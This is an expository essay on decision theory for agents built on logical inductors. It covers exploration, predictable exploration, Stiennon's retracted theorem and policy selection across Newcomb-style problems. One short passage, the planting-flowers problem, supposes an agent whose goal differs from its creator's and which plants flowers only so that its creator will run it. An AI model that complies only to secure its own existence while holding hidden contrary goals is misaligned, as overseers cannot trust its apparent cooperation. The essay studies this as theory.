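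A commenter on the essay pointed out that an agent can learn mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents that it has enough computing power to simulate. Here, those are the agents at earlier stages. The reply was that every agent in the series follows the same rules, so learning from the others does not make any of them explore less.

The agent could also explore less and less often. At a rate of 1/n, it would explore about 14 times in the first million stages and would never stop exploring. At a rate of 1/2^n, it would expect to explore about once in its whole history, which is too little to learn from. But bad beliefs last much longer when exploration is rare. At a rate of 1/n, the trader with 1,000 dollars would take something like 10^434 stages to run out of money. Conditional estimates also get worse as their condition becomes less likely. *Musings on Exploration* supports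 this with a theorem about a related kind of estimator. If the price of "A_n = 10" is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the price of a conjunction becomes an error of 0.1 in the conditional price.

The essay favours agents that explore only when they expect the value of what they learn to outweigh what they lose by exploring. Its model is AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment. The essay acknowledges that AIXI can get stuck in much the same way as the five-and-ten agent. If AIXI starts out nearly convinced that any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell, it sticks to that sequence and never finds out otherwise.

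Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, agree that randomising over actions can deal with the problem, but find it unsatisfactory to require randomisation. Instead of conditional expectations, their theory uses hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The hypotheses bid in an auction, and none can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a regular allowance, so one that keeps promising more than the agent expects will be tested repeatedly.

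In the five-and-ten problem, the reward promised by the hypothesis "take 10, which pays 1" is always correct. Under the theory's criterion, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, so the fraction of rounds in which it doesn't take 10 goes to zero. No hypothesis can play the role of the wealthy trader, because a hypothesis can only bid for its own recommendation and can't bet against another's. The theory achieves this partly by leaving the reward of an untaken option undefined, so it provides a way to choose well without determining what the other option would have paid.

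### When the payoff depends on the prediction

Garrabrant considers the danger of bad actions the lesser objection to exploration. The larger one appears when the payoff depends on what the inductor predicts:

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

The agent still gets a little more for taking 10, but it gets far more if the inductor expects it to take 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize behind. Here the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent, since both use P_n. Leaving aside the small effect of ε on the prices, the payoffs are:

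| | Agent takes 5 | Agent takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The inductor is almost certain of 5 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| The inductor is almost certain of 10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

If a program always returned 5, the inductor would soon be almost certain of 5, and the program would earn 0.105 per stage. The exploring agent ends up with about 0.010. Suppose it starts out taking 5 nearly every time. When it explores, it takes 10 while the inductor is still almost certain of 5, and receives 0.110. The expected payoff is therefore higher given 10 than given 5, so the agent switches to 10. The inductor learns to predict this, which moves the agent to the bottom row of the table. If the agent now explores by taking 5, it gets only 0.005, so it has no reason to switch back.

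The agent can take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. Garrabrant points out that the action can be more predictable in one case than in the other. If the agent normally takes 5, the inductor learns to predict 5, but taking 5 on an unforeseeable occasion leaves the prediction unchanged. All of the agent's evidence about the action it takes less often comes from these unforeseeable occasions, and it uses that evidence to decide what to do normally.

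The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent defects at random, the opponent can't predict this and still cooperates, so the agent gains by defecting. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off than if they had kept cooperating.

The complaint against the agent is that its way of choosing determines which row of the table it faces, and its comparison at stage n leaves that out. A defender could say that the agent makes no mistake at any single stage, because the prediction is fixed by the time it chooses and taking 10 then yields 0.005 more. The causal recipe recommended defection against an identical program on the same grounds.

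Better conditional expectations at stage n would therefore not help. In the five-and-ten problem, the expected payoff given 10 was wrong, and Eisenstat's proofs or some exploration could correct it. Here the comparison is accurate for a fixed prediction, and it leads the agent to take 10. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues learn to leave the smaller prize in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor predicts their choices correctly. If they faced Garrabrant's payoff, the hypothesis "take 5, which pays 0.105" would earn that amount only if the inductor predicted the tests. On rare tests that it did not predict, the hypothesis would earn 0.005 and lose its credit.

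This suggests making the exploration foreseeable, though *Predictable Exploration* warns that if the inductor can foresee it too, the conditional expectations for other actions may again be poor. The other option is to evaluate the actions from an earlier stage. At stage n, the agent can look up P_n(A_n = 5), which is the same whichever action the agent considers. At a much earlier stage, that number is still uncertain, and an inductor that had learned how closely such predictions follow the agent's choices would expect a payoff of about 0.105 given 5 and about 0.010 given 10.

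## Conditioning on an earlier stage

An agent at stage n can evaluate "if A were so, then B" by the conditional price P_k(B given A), where k is an earlier stage at which A is still open. An agent that follows this rule gives each action a the value E_k(U_n given A_n = a) and takes the action with the highest value. "Open" must be read in terms of price here, because the conditional price is of little use once P_k(A) is near zero.

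*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) defends using prices from an unfinished calculation as a guide to what would have happened by comparing two views of a decision problem. The designer sees the problem as a function, since different agents can be put into it and each gets a payoff. An agent inside the problem sees no function, because it is one particular program with one particular payoff. At an early stage, the inductor has worked out neither the action nor the payoff, so its prices still describe how one varies with the other, much as the designer sees it. Each choice of k gives a somewhat different function, and abramdemski does not think any of them is the correct one. But abramdemski trusts new theories of counterfactuals even less, because a theorist can build whatever answer seems right into the word "counterfactual".

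### Testing beliefs at the early stage

Going back to stage k does not by itself correct a bad belief. Suppose the five-and-ten agent compares its expected payoffs at stage k instead of stage n, and the wealthy trader also places its bets at stage k. The agent still takes 5, so the bets about taking 10 are void and the trader keeps its wealth.

Even at the earlier stage, the inductor may be nearly certain that the condition is false. If the agent takes 5 every time, the inductor learns the pattern early, as it did with the slow program S, and the price of "A_n = 10" at stage k falls towards zero as k grows, even if n is much larger than k.

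Exploration can keep the condition open, but only if it cannot be predicted from the stage-k prices. A predictor must still be able to anticipate it, or the agent will again learn only about unforeseen actions. *Predictable Exploration* meets both requirements by having the agent consult the prices at an early stage to decide whether to explore, which makes the decision unpredictable at that stage but easy to predict later.

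In 2018 Nisan Stiennon wrote out such an agent in detail. With two actions, 1 and 2, and small thresholds ε and δ, it works as follows:

1. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the price of G at stage k is below ε". The agent explores if G is true.
2. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "the price of H at stage k is below 1/2". When the agent explores, it takes action 1 if H is true and action 2 if H is false.
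3. When the agent does not explore, it takes the action with the highest expected payoff.
4. The expected payoff of action a is normally E_n(U_n given A_n = a). If the stage-n price of "A_n = a" is below δ, the agent uses E_k(U_n given A_n = a and G) instead.

Like the similar sentence in Garrabrant's exploring agent, G ends up with a price very close to ε, and no efficient trader at stage k can predict whether the price will be above or below ε. With ε = 0.01, the price might be 0.010002 for one value of n and 0.009997 for the next, and the agent would explore only in the second case. In the long run it explores about 1% of the time and takes each action about half of those times.

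By stage n − 1 a trader can tell whether the agent will explore, provided k is so much smaller than n that the trader has time to rerun the inductor up to stage k. The trader can then compare the prices of G and H with ε exactly. As a result, the prices of G and H at stage n − 1 are close to 0 or 1, and so is the price of whatever action the agent takes when exploring.

The fourth rule uses stage k only for actions the agent is very unlikely to take, and for these it conditions on G as well as on the action. The price of "A_n = 2 and G" at stage k is about ε/2, which is low but does not shrink as n grows. A trader who bets wrongly on what follows from action 2 therefore loses money about once every 2/ε stages.

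A fixed ε also ensures that no efficient method can pick out a sequence of stages at which the agent explores noticeably less than usual. If exploration instead became ever rarer, the agent might never explore at some sparse but easily described set of stages, and false beliefs about those stages could survive.

One commenter on *Predictable Exploration* describes ordinary exploration as cutting every logical link between the agent's action and other facts. The agent then counts whatever still correlates with the action as an effect of it. But some of those links are valuable, such as the one that lets a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma foresee the agent's cooperation. Exploration that others can predict keeps those links in place.

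### Agent Simulates Predictor

The standard test for such an agent is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if the predictor expects it to take both ("two-boxing"). The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out what the predictor will do. It therefore treats the contents of the boxes as given and takes both. The predictor foresees this by general reasoning and leaves the second box empty.

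*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a version that uses proof search, based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, with no limit on length. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and takes the action in the first such proof it finds.

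If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by writing out the predictor's whole search, and so prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the highest payoff the agent can prove is $1,000, from two-boxing. The agent therefore two-boxes in both cases. This argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. If the agent and predictor swap proof systems and search limits, the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

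A commenter on the essay says one could defend the agent that two-boxes, because its axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay nothing.

For logical inductors, abramdemski restates the problem with an agent that uses P_n and a predictor that uses P_g(n), where g(n) is less than n. The predictor might fill the box when its price for one-boxing exceeds some cutoff, such as 95%, or put in an amount proportional to that price. Stiennon uses the proportional rule and a predictor just one stage behind the agent:

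U_n = 10^6 × P_(n−1)(A_n = 1) + 10^3 if A_n = 2

Here action 1 is one-boxing and action 2 is two-boxing. Suppose the agent usually one-boxes, so that the predictor's price for one-boxing is close to 1. The two kinds of exploration then lead to these values:

| Source of the value for two-boxing | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exploration | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Stage k, with predictable exploration | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

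Ordinary exploration misleads this agent as it misled Garrabrant's. When the agent explores by two-boxing, the predictor doesn't foresee it and has filled the box. The agent therefore learns to two-box regularly and ends up with 1,000. With predictable exploration, the predictor foresees when the agent will explore by two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The stage-k prices come to reflect this, and the agent keeps one-boxing.

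The second agent cannot get stuck two-boxing. Suppose it usually two-boxes. The predictor expects this, so two-boxing pays 1,000. One-boxing is now the unlikely action, so the agent takes the value of one-boxing from stage k. When the agent explores into one-boxing, the predictor foresees it and fills the box, which gives a value of about 1,000,000. The agent therefore switches to one-boxing. With ε = 0.01, exploration then makes it two-box at about one stage in 200, which lowers its average payoff to about 995,000.

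Stage k has to come well before the predictor's stage, not just before the agent's. If the predictor stopped at stage g(n) and k came later, the predictor could not foresee the exploration, and two-boxing would again seem to be worth 1,001,000.

An agent that relies on proofs could try to do the same by starting with a short search. In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, its author considers a predictor that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and an agent that uses Peano arithmetic alone. An agent that always stopped early would one-box, because it could see that there would be a short proof of its one-boxing for the predictor to find. But a useful agent should stop early in this problem and think longer in others. To do that, it needs a proof length at which it can prove both that the predictor could still prove what the agent does if the agent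 acted now, and that the predictor will not reach false conclusions in its limited time.

According to the comment, such a length is very unlikely to exist because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A logical inductor, however, can come to trust a stronger theory from experience, without proving it sound. The comment therefore concludes that a suitable range of stages probably exists for inductors. The argument only makes such a range likely and does not identify it.

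*Predictable Exploration* points out that exploring single actions predictably can teach an agent which action to settle on, but not how to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An agent that explores heads loses against an opponent who foresees its choices, and so does one that explores tails. Neither test reveals that an unpredictable mixture would win half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that explores cooperation predictably may find that its opponent defects.

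### The cost of ignorance

The stage-k prices are useful because they leave the agent's action open, but they leave many other things open as well. Stiennon illustrates the cost by adding a bonus for two-boxing:

U_n = 10^6 × P_(n−1)(A_n = 1) + 10^3 if A_n = 2 + 10^6 if A_n = 2 and X is true

X is a sentence equivalent to "the price of X at stage n − 1 is below 1/2". The price of X at that stage is very close to 1/2, so the predictor can't tell whether X is true. The agent can, because it has run the inductor through stage n − 1 and can look up the price. Stiennon assumes that the stage-n prices also reflect this knowledge.

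The best an agent can do is to two-box exactly when X is true. Leaving exploration aside, the four possible rules give these payoffs:

| Rule | P_(n−1)(A_n = 1) | Payoff if X is true | Payoff if X is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 501,000 |
| Two-box only if X is true | 0.5 | 1,501,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,500 |
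| Two-box only if X is false | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |

Suppose the agent follows the third rule and the predictor knows it. When X is false, the agent should one-box, and it correctly values this at 500,000 using its stage-n prices. But it takes the value of two-boxing from stage k. The predictor would foresee exploratory two-boxing, so the large box would be empty and the agent would get the sure 1,000. At stage k the price of X is about 1/2, so the expected payoff also includes half of the bonus, for a total of 1,000 + 500,000 = 501,000. This exceeds 500,000, so the agent two-boxes, which contradicts the assumption that it two-boxes only when X is true.

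The agent knows at stage n that there will be no bonus, but rule 4 does not take this into account. The same calculation for the other three rules shows that only "always one-box" is stable. Under that rule, the agent values two-boxing at 501,000 whether or not X is true, and it values one-boxing at 1,000,000.

With Stiennon's numbers, the agent loses only 500 on average by always one-boxing. A larger bonus makes the loss serious. If the bonus were 1,800,000, the agent would value two-boxing at 901,000 and would still always one-box. It would earn 1,000,000, but it would earn 1,400,500 on average if it two-boxed only when X is true.

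### Combining two stages

Stiennon's repair takes the connection between action and payoff from stage k and the facts of the case from stage n. In place of P_k(B given A), the agent uses

Σ_y P_k(B given A and Y = y) × P_n(Y = y)

where the sum runs over the possible values y of some quantity Y. This Y has to be independent of A at stage k, so that learning whether A is true would not change the stage-k probabilities of its values.

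The formula comes from the ordinary rule for splitting a probability into cases. At stage k, P_k(B given A) is the sum over y of P_k(B given A and Y = y) × P_k(Y = y given A). If Y is independent of A, the second factor equals P_k(Y = y), which the repair replaces with the better-informed P_n(Y = y). The result combines an estimate of what A would bring about in each case, made while A was still open, with what the agent has since learned about which case it is in.

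The independence condition keeps the agent from holding the wrong facts fixed. Suppose Y were the predictor's forecast. At stage n the agent knows that the forecast is "one-boxing", and if it held this fixed while supposing that it two-boxes, it would again expect a payoff of 1,001,000. The condition rules out this choice of Y because the forecast and the exploratory action are almost perfectly correlated at stage k. It thus serves part of the same purpose as Garrabrant's distinction between facts that the reasoner controls and facts that are separate.

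In the bonus problem, X itself can serve as Y, since at stage k it has a price of about 1/2 whichever action the agent explores. If the agent two-boxes only when X is true, the values are now:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| X is false | 500,000 (from stage n) | 1,000 (combined formula) |
| X is true | 1,000,000 (combined formula) | 1,501,000 (from stage n) |

When X is false, the formula gives all its weight to the case without a bonus, and the agent one-boxes. When X is true, the agent two-boxes. The contradiction is gone, and the other three rules are no longer stable.

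The detailed version of the agent conditions both factors on exploration, G, so the second becomes P_n(Y = y given G). This looks like a weak point, because by stage n the inductor has usually concluded that the agent is not exploring. P_n(G) is then near zero, and the conditional probability is unreliable because it is a ratio with P_n(G) as its denominator. The simpler formula above avoids this problem.

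Often the facts that matter are not independent of the action. For this case, Stiennon lets X be the joint truth values of a list of informative sentences and constructs Y from X and added randomness. Y should carry as much information about X as possible while revealing nothing about the action. Stiennon calls this a problem of differential privacy, the field that studies how to publish statistics without exposing the people they describe.

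A small example with invented numbers shows how the construction works. Suppose X is a single sentence, and at stage k, given exploration, it has probability 0.5 if the agent one-boxes and 0.75 if it two-boxes. Y gets three values:

| Value of Y | Probability under either action | X if the agent one-boxes | X if the agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | True | True |
| b | 0.25 | False | True |
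| c | 0.25 | False | False |

The probabilities of a, b and c are the same for both actions, so Y is independent of the agent's action. But the action and Y together determine X. Splitting the cases, such as dividing "one-boxes and X is false" between b and c, requires randomness, which comes from more sentences about their own stage-k prices.

### A theorem and its correction

Stiennon claimed a general result for agents of this kind. The payoff may depend on the agent's action, on the prices that predictors at various earlier stages give to each action, and on sentences like X that are unpredictable at those stages. The payoff must be computable from these in polynomial time, and the predictors' stages must not grow too slowly with n. The theorem states that there is a logical inductor for which, at every n, some choice of k, ε, δ and Y makes the agent do at least as well as any agent that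 always takes the same action, up to an error that goes to zero as n grows.

The proof sketch chooses k below the stage of the weakest predictor, so that every predictor can foresee the exploration. If the agent takes the best constant action, the stage-n prices give that action its correct value, and the combined formula assigns each alternative the payoff an agent would get by always taking it, so the agent has no reason to switch. The belief that the agent will take the best constant action is therefore self-fulfilling, and a trader with a large enough budget can keep the inductor believing it.

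The theorem guarantees only that a suitable inductor exists, and a variant of the bonus problem suggests why. Let the bonus be 600,000. Always one-boxing is the best rule, and it is stable, because even when X is true the agent values two-boxing at only 601,000. But two-boxing only when X is true is also stable. Under that rule, when X is true, two-boxing is worth 500,000 + 1,000 + 600,000 = 1,101,000, against 1,000,000 for one-boxing. When X is false, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 1,000. An agent following this rule averages 800,500 and sees no reason to change it. The wealthy trader in the proof prevents the inductor from settling into inferior rules like this one.

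Stiennon later withdrew the result as stated, for two reasons. The first is that the construction chooses Y to maximise the information it carries about X given the action, when it should maximise the information Y carries about X by itself.

The bonus problem shows the difference. Let Z be the sentence "X is true exactly when the agent one-boxes". Given exploration, each action has probability 1/2 at stage k, and so does X, so Z is independent of the action. Given the action, Z determines whether X is true. By the original measure, Z is therefore as good a choice for Y as X. But suppose X is false and the agent one-boxes, which makes Z false. If the agent holds Z fixed and supposes that it two-boxes, X must be true. The agent then expects a bonus, values two-boxing at 1,001,000 and two-boxes. The corrected measure rules out Z because Z alone carries no information about X.

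Stiennon's second reason is that the result depends heavily on the choice of X, and a richer list of sentences is not enough to fix this. For example, if Z is added to the list, Y has to carry as much information as possible about X and Z together without revealing the action. Y can carry at most one bit, and "Y = X" and "Y = Z" both reach that limit, so they tie. With only X on the list, the corrected measure picked the right quantity to hold fixed. The prices at stage k cannot break the tie, because they are symmetric in X and Z. To prefer X, one already has to know that two-boxing would leave X unchanged.

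The treatment of the original Agent Simulates Predictor survives the correction because it uses predictable exploration and no Y. The combined formula also survives as a way of using later knowledge, provided that someone supplies a fact like X that the action does not affect. The theorem does not survive, nor does the hope of finding Y mechanically from a long enough list. Stiennon had wanted the inductor's own traders to find Y, and had hoped to avoid giving the agent a good value of k. The agent also still compares individual actions at stage n rather than whole rules such as "two-box only if X is true", so it can stay in the habit that earns 800,500 when a better one is available.

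## Choosing a policy at an early stage

Comparing whole rules matters most when an agent's payoff depends on what it would have done in a situation that it knows it isn't in. Garrabrant's second obstacle for agents based on logical inductors is a problem of this kind. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10, and it also knows a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor with far more computing power doesn't know the bit, but it can work out what the agent would do on learning either value. The payoff is

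U_n = (A_n + 100 × b_n × Q_n(A_n = 5 given b_n = 0)) / 1000

A second logical inductor, Q_n, supplies the predictor's probabilities and learns each bit long after the agent does. The agent gets a bonus only if the bit is 1. The bonus is at most 0.1 and depends on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0.

| Rule | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
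|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 on 0 and 10 on 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Take 10 on 0 and 5 on 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that already knows the bit always takes 10. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win, and taking 10 yields 0.005 more. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on how the agent responds to a 0, so its present action can't affect the bonus, and taking 10 again yields 0.005 more. Both comparisons are accurate, and the agent averages 0.010. Predictable exploration doesn't help, because this predictor foresees every exploratory choice.

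Conditioning on an earlier stage helps only partly. Before the agent learns the bit, taking 5 is worth 0.055 and taking 10 is worth 0.010, so an agent that compares single actions at that stage always takes 5. The loss is small only because 5 and 10 are close together. If the larger number were 50, the best rule would average 0.0775, compared with 0.055 for always taking 5 and 0.050 for always taking 50. To average 0.0775, the agent has to use the bit in one case and keep the bonus in the other.

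Garrabrant considers such situations common. For example, people who have no secret may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that others can't infer anything from a refusal when they do have a secret. The problem also makes the agent unstable. Before learning the bit, it would like to commit to taking 5 if the bit is 0, but once it sees the 0, it takes 10.

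### Updateless agents and their prior

Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), an agent handles such problems by choosing the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes two versions. (Demski is the abramdemski of the earlier essays.) In version 1.0, the agent considers one observation at a time and picks the response with the highest expected payoff under its original probabilities, its prior. In version 1.1, it picks the responses to all possible observations together.

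Both versions earn 0.0575 from the hidden bit, but they can choose differently when the value of one response depends on another. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. Suppose its prior gives a 90% chance that it presses red in the other round. Red then has an expected value of $4.50 and green $1, so version 1.0 presses red. Version 1.1 compares complete plans and presses green twice. Stiennon's agent could stay in its inferior habit for the same reason that version 1.0 presses red.

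Both versions need a prior, and a logical inductor has no obvious one to go back to. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to build an updateless agent from a universal inductor, which learns only by conditioning, and explains that the attempt confused two kinds of ignorance. Such an agent can return to ignorance of which logical theory it is in, but not to ignorance of the results of computations.

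### The selection procedure

*Predictable Exploration* suggested using an early stage of the inductor in place of a prior, and called the result a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". In the 2017 essay on policy selection, abramdemski turned the suggestion into an algorithm. A policy here is a program that takes the prices P_n as input and returns an action. Writing Π_n for the list of policies under consideration at n, the agent does the following:

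1. Set m = f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n. One possibility is f(n) = log n.
2. Let best_n be the policy p in Π_n with the highest value of E_m(U_x given f(x) = m and policy_x = p).
3. Let policy_n be a random member of Π_n if the agent explores, and best_n otherwise.
4. Run policy_n on P_n and take the action it returns.

The second line contains an unspecified number x where one would expect n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, then f(n) is 20 for every n from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. Such an n has 21 binary digits, while 20 has five, and the gap widens as n grows. At stage 20, the inductor may not yet have sensible prices for sentences long enough to mention n, but it can have them for shorter sentences about "a number x whose selection stage is 20". To ensure this, abramdemski assumes an inductor that withstands traders with exponential running time, whereas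 the standard definition only requires it to withstand polynomial-time traders.

The agents for all those values of n therefore base their choice on the same early expectations. They can still take different actions, because the chosen policy runs on P_n, which has good prices for sentences about n itself. The essay leaves open how much weight each possible x should get.

The third line uses predictable exploration, applied to policies, with f(n) as the early stage. A predictor that runs past stage f(n) can therefore determine which policy the agent is testing and respond to the policy as a whole.

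The list Π_n has to grow, or the best policy might never be on it, but it must grow slowly. Suppose it held 1,000 policies, each worth 0.5, and the early estimates were off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate would probably be close to 0.6, so the agent would keep choosing policies that it overrated by nearly 0.1. A trader could profit by betting against every policy whose estimate was within 0.05 of the highest. It would bet against the whole group because the policy with the highest estimate can change abruptly, while a trader's orders have to vary continuously with prices. These bets would push the inflated estimates down, provided the trader had time to go through the list. abramdemski thinks it quite likely that some rate of growth is slow enough, but doesn't work one out.

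In principle, the early stage could select a program that ignores P_n and computes its own beliefs. The policies that do well in the problems studied so far are mostly quick programs that rely on P_n for the difficult computation. One of them compares the stage-n expectations of the actions and takes the action with the higher one, as the original five-and-ten agent did. *Predictable Exploration* recommends restricting policies to a few important prices, which also keeps the number of policies manageable. If a policy for choosing between two actions depends only on whether each of two prices is high or low, there are four possible situations and 16 possible policies. With 100 prices, there are 2^100 situations and 2^(2^100) policies.

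The hidden bit needs only one price. The policy "take 10 if P_n(b_n = 1) is above 1/2, and otherwise take 5" follows the best rule in the table. At stage m the inductor doesn't know the bit, and once exploration has taught it how the predictor responds to each policy, it should value this one at about 0.0575, more than any other. (The calculation is an application of the algorithm; abramdemski doesn't discuss this problem.)

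In a comment on the essay, Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could commit to ignoring certain facts. abramdemski replied that this works in special cases, but that facts don't divide neatly into those to ignore and those to use. The general question is how to react to a piece of information, which a policy specifies. The best policy for the hidden bit, for example, uses the bit.

### Results on five problems

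The essay goes through a series of decision problems and describes what policy selection converges to in each as n grows. Its arguments are informal, and it gives no theorems or rates of convergence.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent converges to taking 10 because exploration makes it try policies that take 10. The agent can also use the early expectations, from stage m, to identify a bad way of using the later ones, from stage n. If a wealthy trader distorts the prices at stage n, the policy "take the action with the higher stage-n expectation" earns 0.5, while "always take 10" earns 1. The inductor at stage m can learn this from the record.

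Vladimir Nesov posed the counterfactual mugging problem in 2009. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, but once the coin has landed heads, an agent that pays only loses $10.

In the version with a logical coin, Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi, and 1 counts as heads. Omega can make its forecast from prices at an early stage, when the digit is still uncertain, so it doesn't need to know what the agent would do if a mathematical fact were different. It pays out in proportion to the price of "the agent pays" given that the digit is 1. Policy selection then converges to paying, as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). If h is the price of "the digit is 1"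 at that stage, the policy of paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive for any h below 10/11.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares two earlier algorithms on this problem. One uses the inductor's best current estimate of the payoff, so it treats the digit as determined, calculates no benefit from paying, and refuses. The other judges policies by their average reward over all rounds so far, and it pays. But that average depends on which other problems happen to be in the sequence, and abramdemski counts not needing such an arbitrary sequence as an advantage of policy selection.

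Policy selection succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n), like Stiennon's stage k, is well below the predictor's stage, so that the predictor can respond to the choice of policy. If the predictor fills the large box in proportion to its confidence, the agent's policy is to always one-box. If the predictor has a 95% cutoff, the agent can do slightly better by one-boxing just over 95% of the time. For example, one-boxing 96% of the time would earn $1,000,040 on average.

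The same reasoning suggests how to avoid the difficulty in Stiennon's bonus problem, where an agent that compared single actions could keep following an inferior rule. An agent that selects policies would compare the whole policy "two-box only if X is true" with "always one-box" and choose whichever earns more given the bonus offered.

The planting-flowers problem concerns an agent whose creator wants flowers but has given it some other goal. The creator inspects the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Suppose it values existing without planting at 100, existing and planting at 90, and not existing at 0. An agent that takes its existence for granted compares 100 with 90 and doesn't plant, so the creator never runs it. At an early enough stage, the agent instead compares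 a policy of planting, worth 90, with a policy of not planting, worth 0.

Here the inductor must still be uncertain at the selection stage whether the agent exists. That is possible if U_n also assigns payoffs to worlds in which the creator never runs the agent. If the deductive process contains axioms about the agent or records of its sensory observations, the inductor may infer before the selection stage that the agent exists, in which case policy selection fails. abramdemski observes that the answer depends on how one writes the problem down.

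XOR blackmail involves a predictor who knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent and how the agent responds to letters demanding money. The predictor sends such a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has struck, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".) With a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1,000,000, and a demand for $1,000, the two policies compare as follows:

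| Policy | When the letter arrives | Expected loss from the disaster | Expected payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Only after a disaster | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Pay | Only if there was no disaster | $10,000 | $990 | $10,990 |

An agent that conditions on its action after reading the letter expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 from the disaster if it refuses, so it pays. An agent that compares policies before the letter arrives chooses to refuse, because its choice of policy doesn't change the chance of a disaster.

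In terms of inductors, the agent learns of the letter when the letter enters its deductive process. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor runs a copy of the agent whose deductive process contains the letter whether or not it is really sent. The policy must determine how both the copy and the real agent respond, and the agent must choose it before it is settled whether the letter arrives.

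### One problem, many functions

Policy selection gets these results using only ordinary conditional expectations, with no special theory of counterfactuals, and abramdemski thinks conditioning is all an agent will ever have. In XOR blackmail, an agent gets the wrong answer if it conditions on an action after the letter arrives, but the right answer if it conditions on a policy beforehand. Choosing the stage and what to condition on therefore achieves what others expect from a theory of counterfactuals.

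Different early stages can supply very different functions, which abramdemski calls "functional forms" of the decision problem. The price history invented earlier for a binary digit of pi gives an example. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if that digit is 1 and pays up to $100 if it is 0.

| Selection stage | Price of "the digit is 1" | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | $48.30 |
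| 100,000 | 0.50 | $45.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.96 | −$5.60 |
| Beyond 10^12 | 0.999 | −$9.89 |

According to abramdemski, none of these is the correct function, though some stages have most of the properties one would want from a counterfactual. A critic can object that the last row is the most accurate, because the digit is 1 and could not have been anything else, so a policy of paying loses $10. A real coin at least had a chance of landing tails, the critic might add, whereas here the only uncertainty came from an unfinished calculation.

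The natural defence is that the agent will face many such digits. About half will be 0, so an agent that always pays earns about $45 per digit if Omega predicts it well. This defence fails if Omega uses the same digit every week. The paying agent then loses $10 every week for a payment it would have received if arithmetic had been different. An agent whose fixed selection stage comes before the digit settles keeps paying, and its procedure includes no step that would make it stop.

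abramdemski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives no insight, but argues that it solves more problems than any other trick known at the time. Its success depends on choosing f well, and the essay gives no principled method for doing so.

### Living with an early choice

The agent doesn't revise its policy once it has chosen one. The sequence U_1, U_2, … doesn't show whether a later version of the agent would want to replace that policy, because the agent at n cares only about U_n. abramdemski therefore considers a single problem that requires several decisions. One policy covers them all, and at each step it takes as input the inductor's current prices and anything the agent has observed.

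If the agent comes to think that another policy, about equally fast, would do better, it doesn't need to replace its current policy. The current policy can look up what the inductor expects the other policy to do, and do that. So abramdemski thinks one could probably prove some kind of consistency over time, given a limit on how long policies may run. The argument leaves aside offers of a reward for self-modification and changes that only make the code faster.

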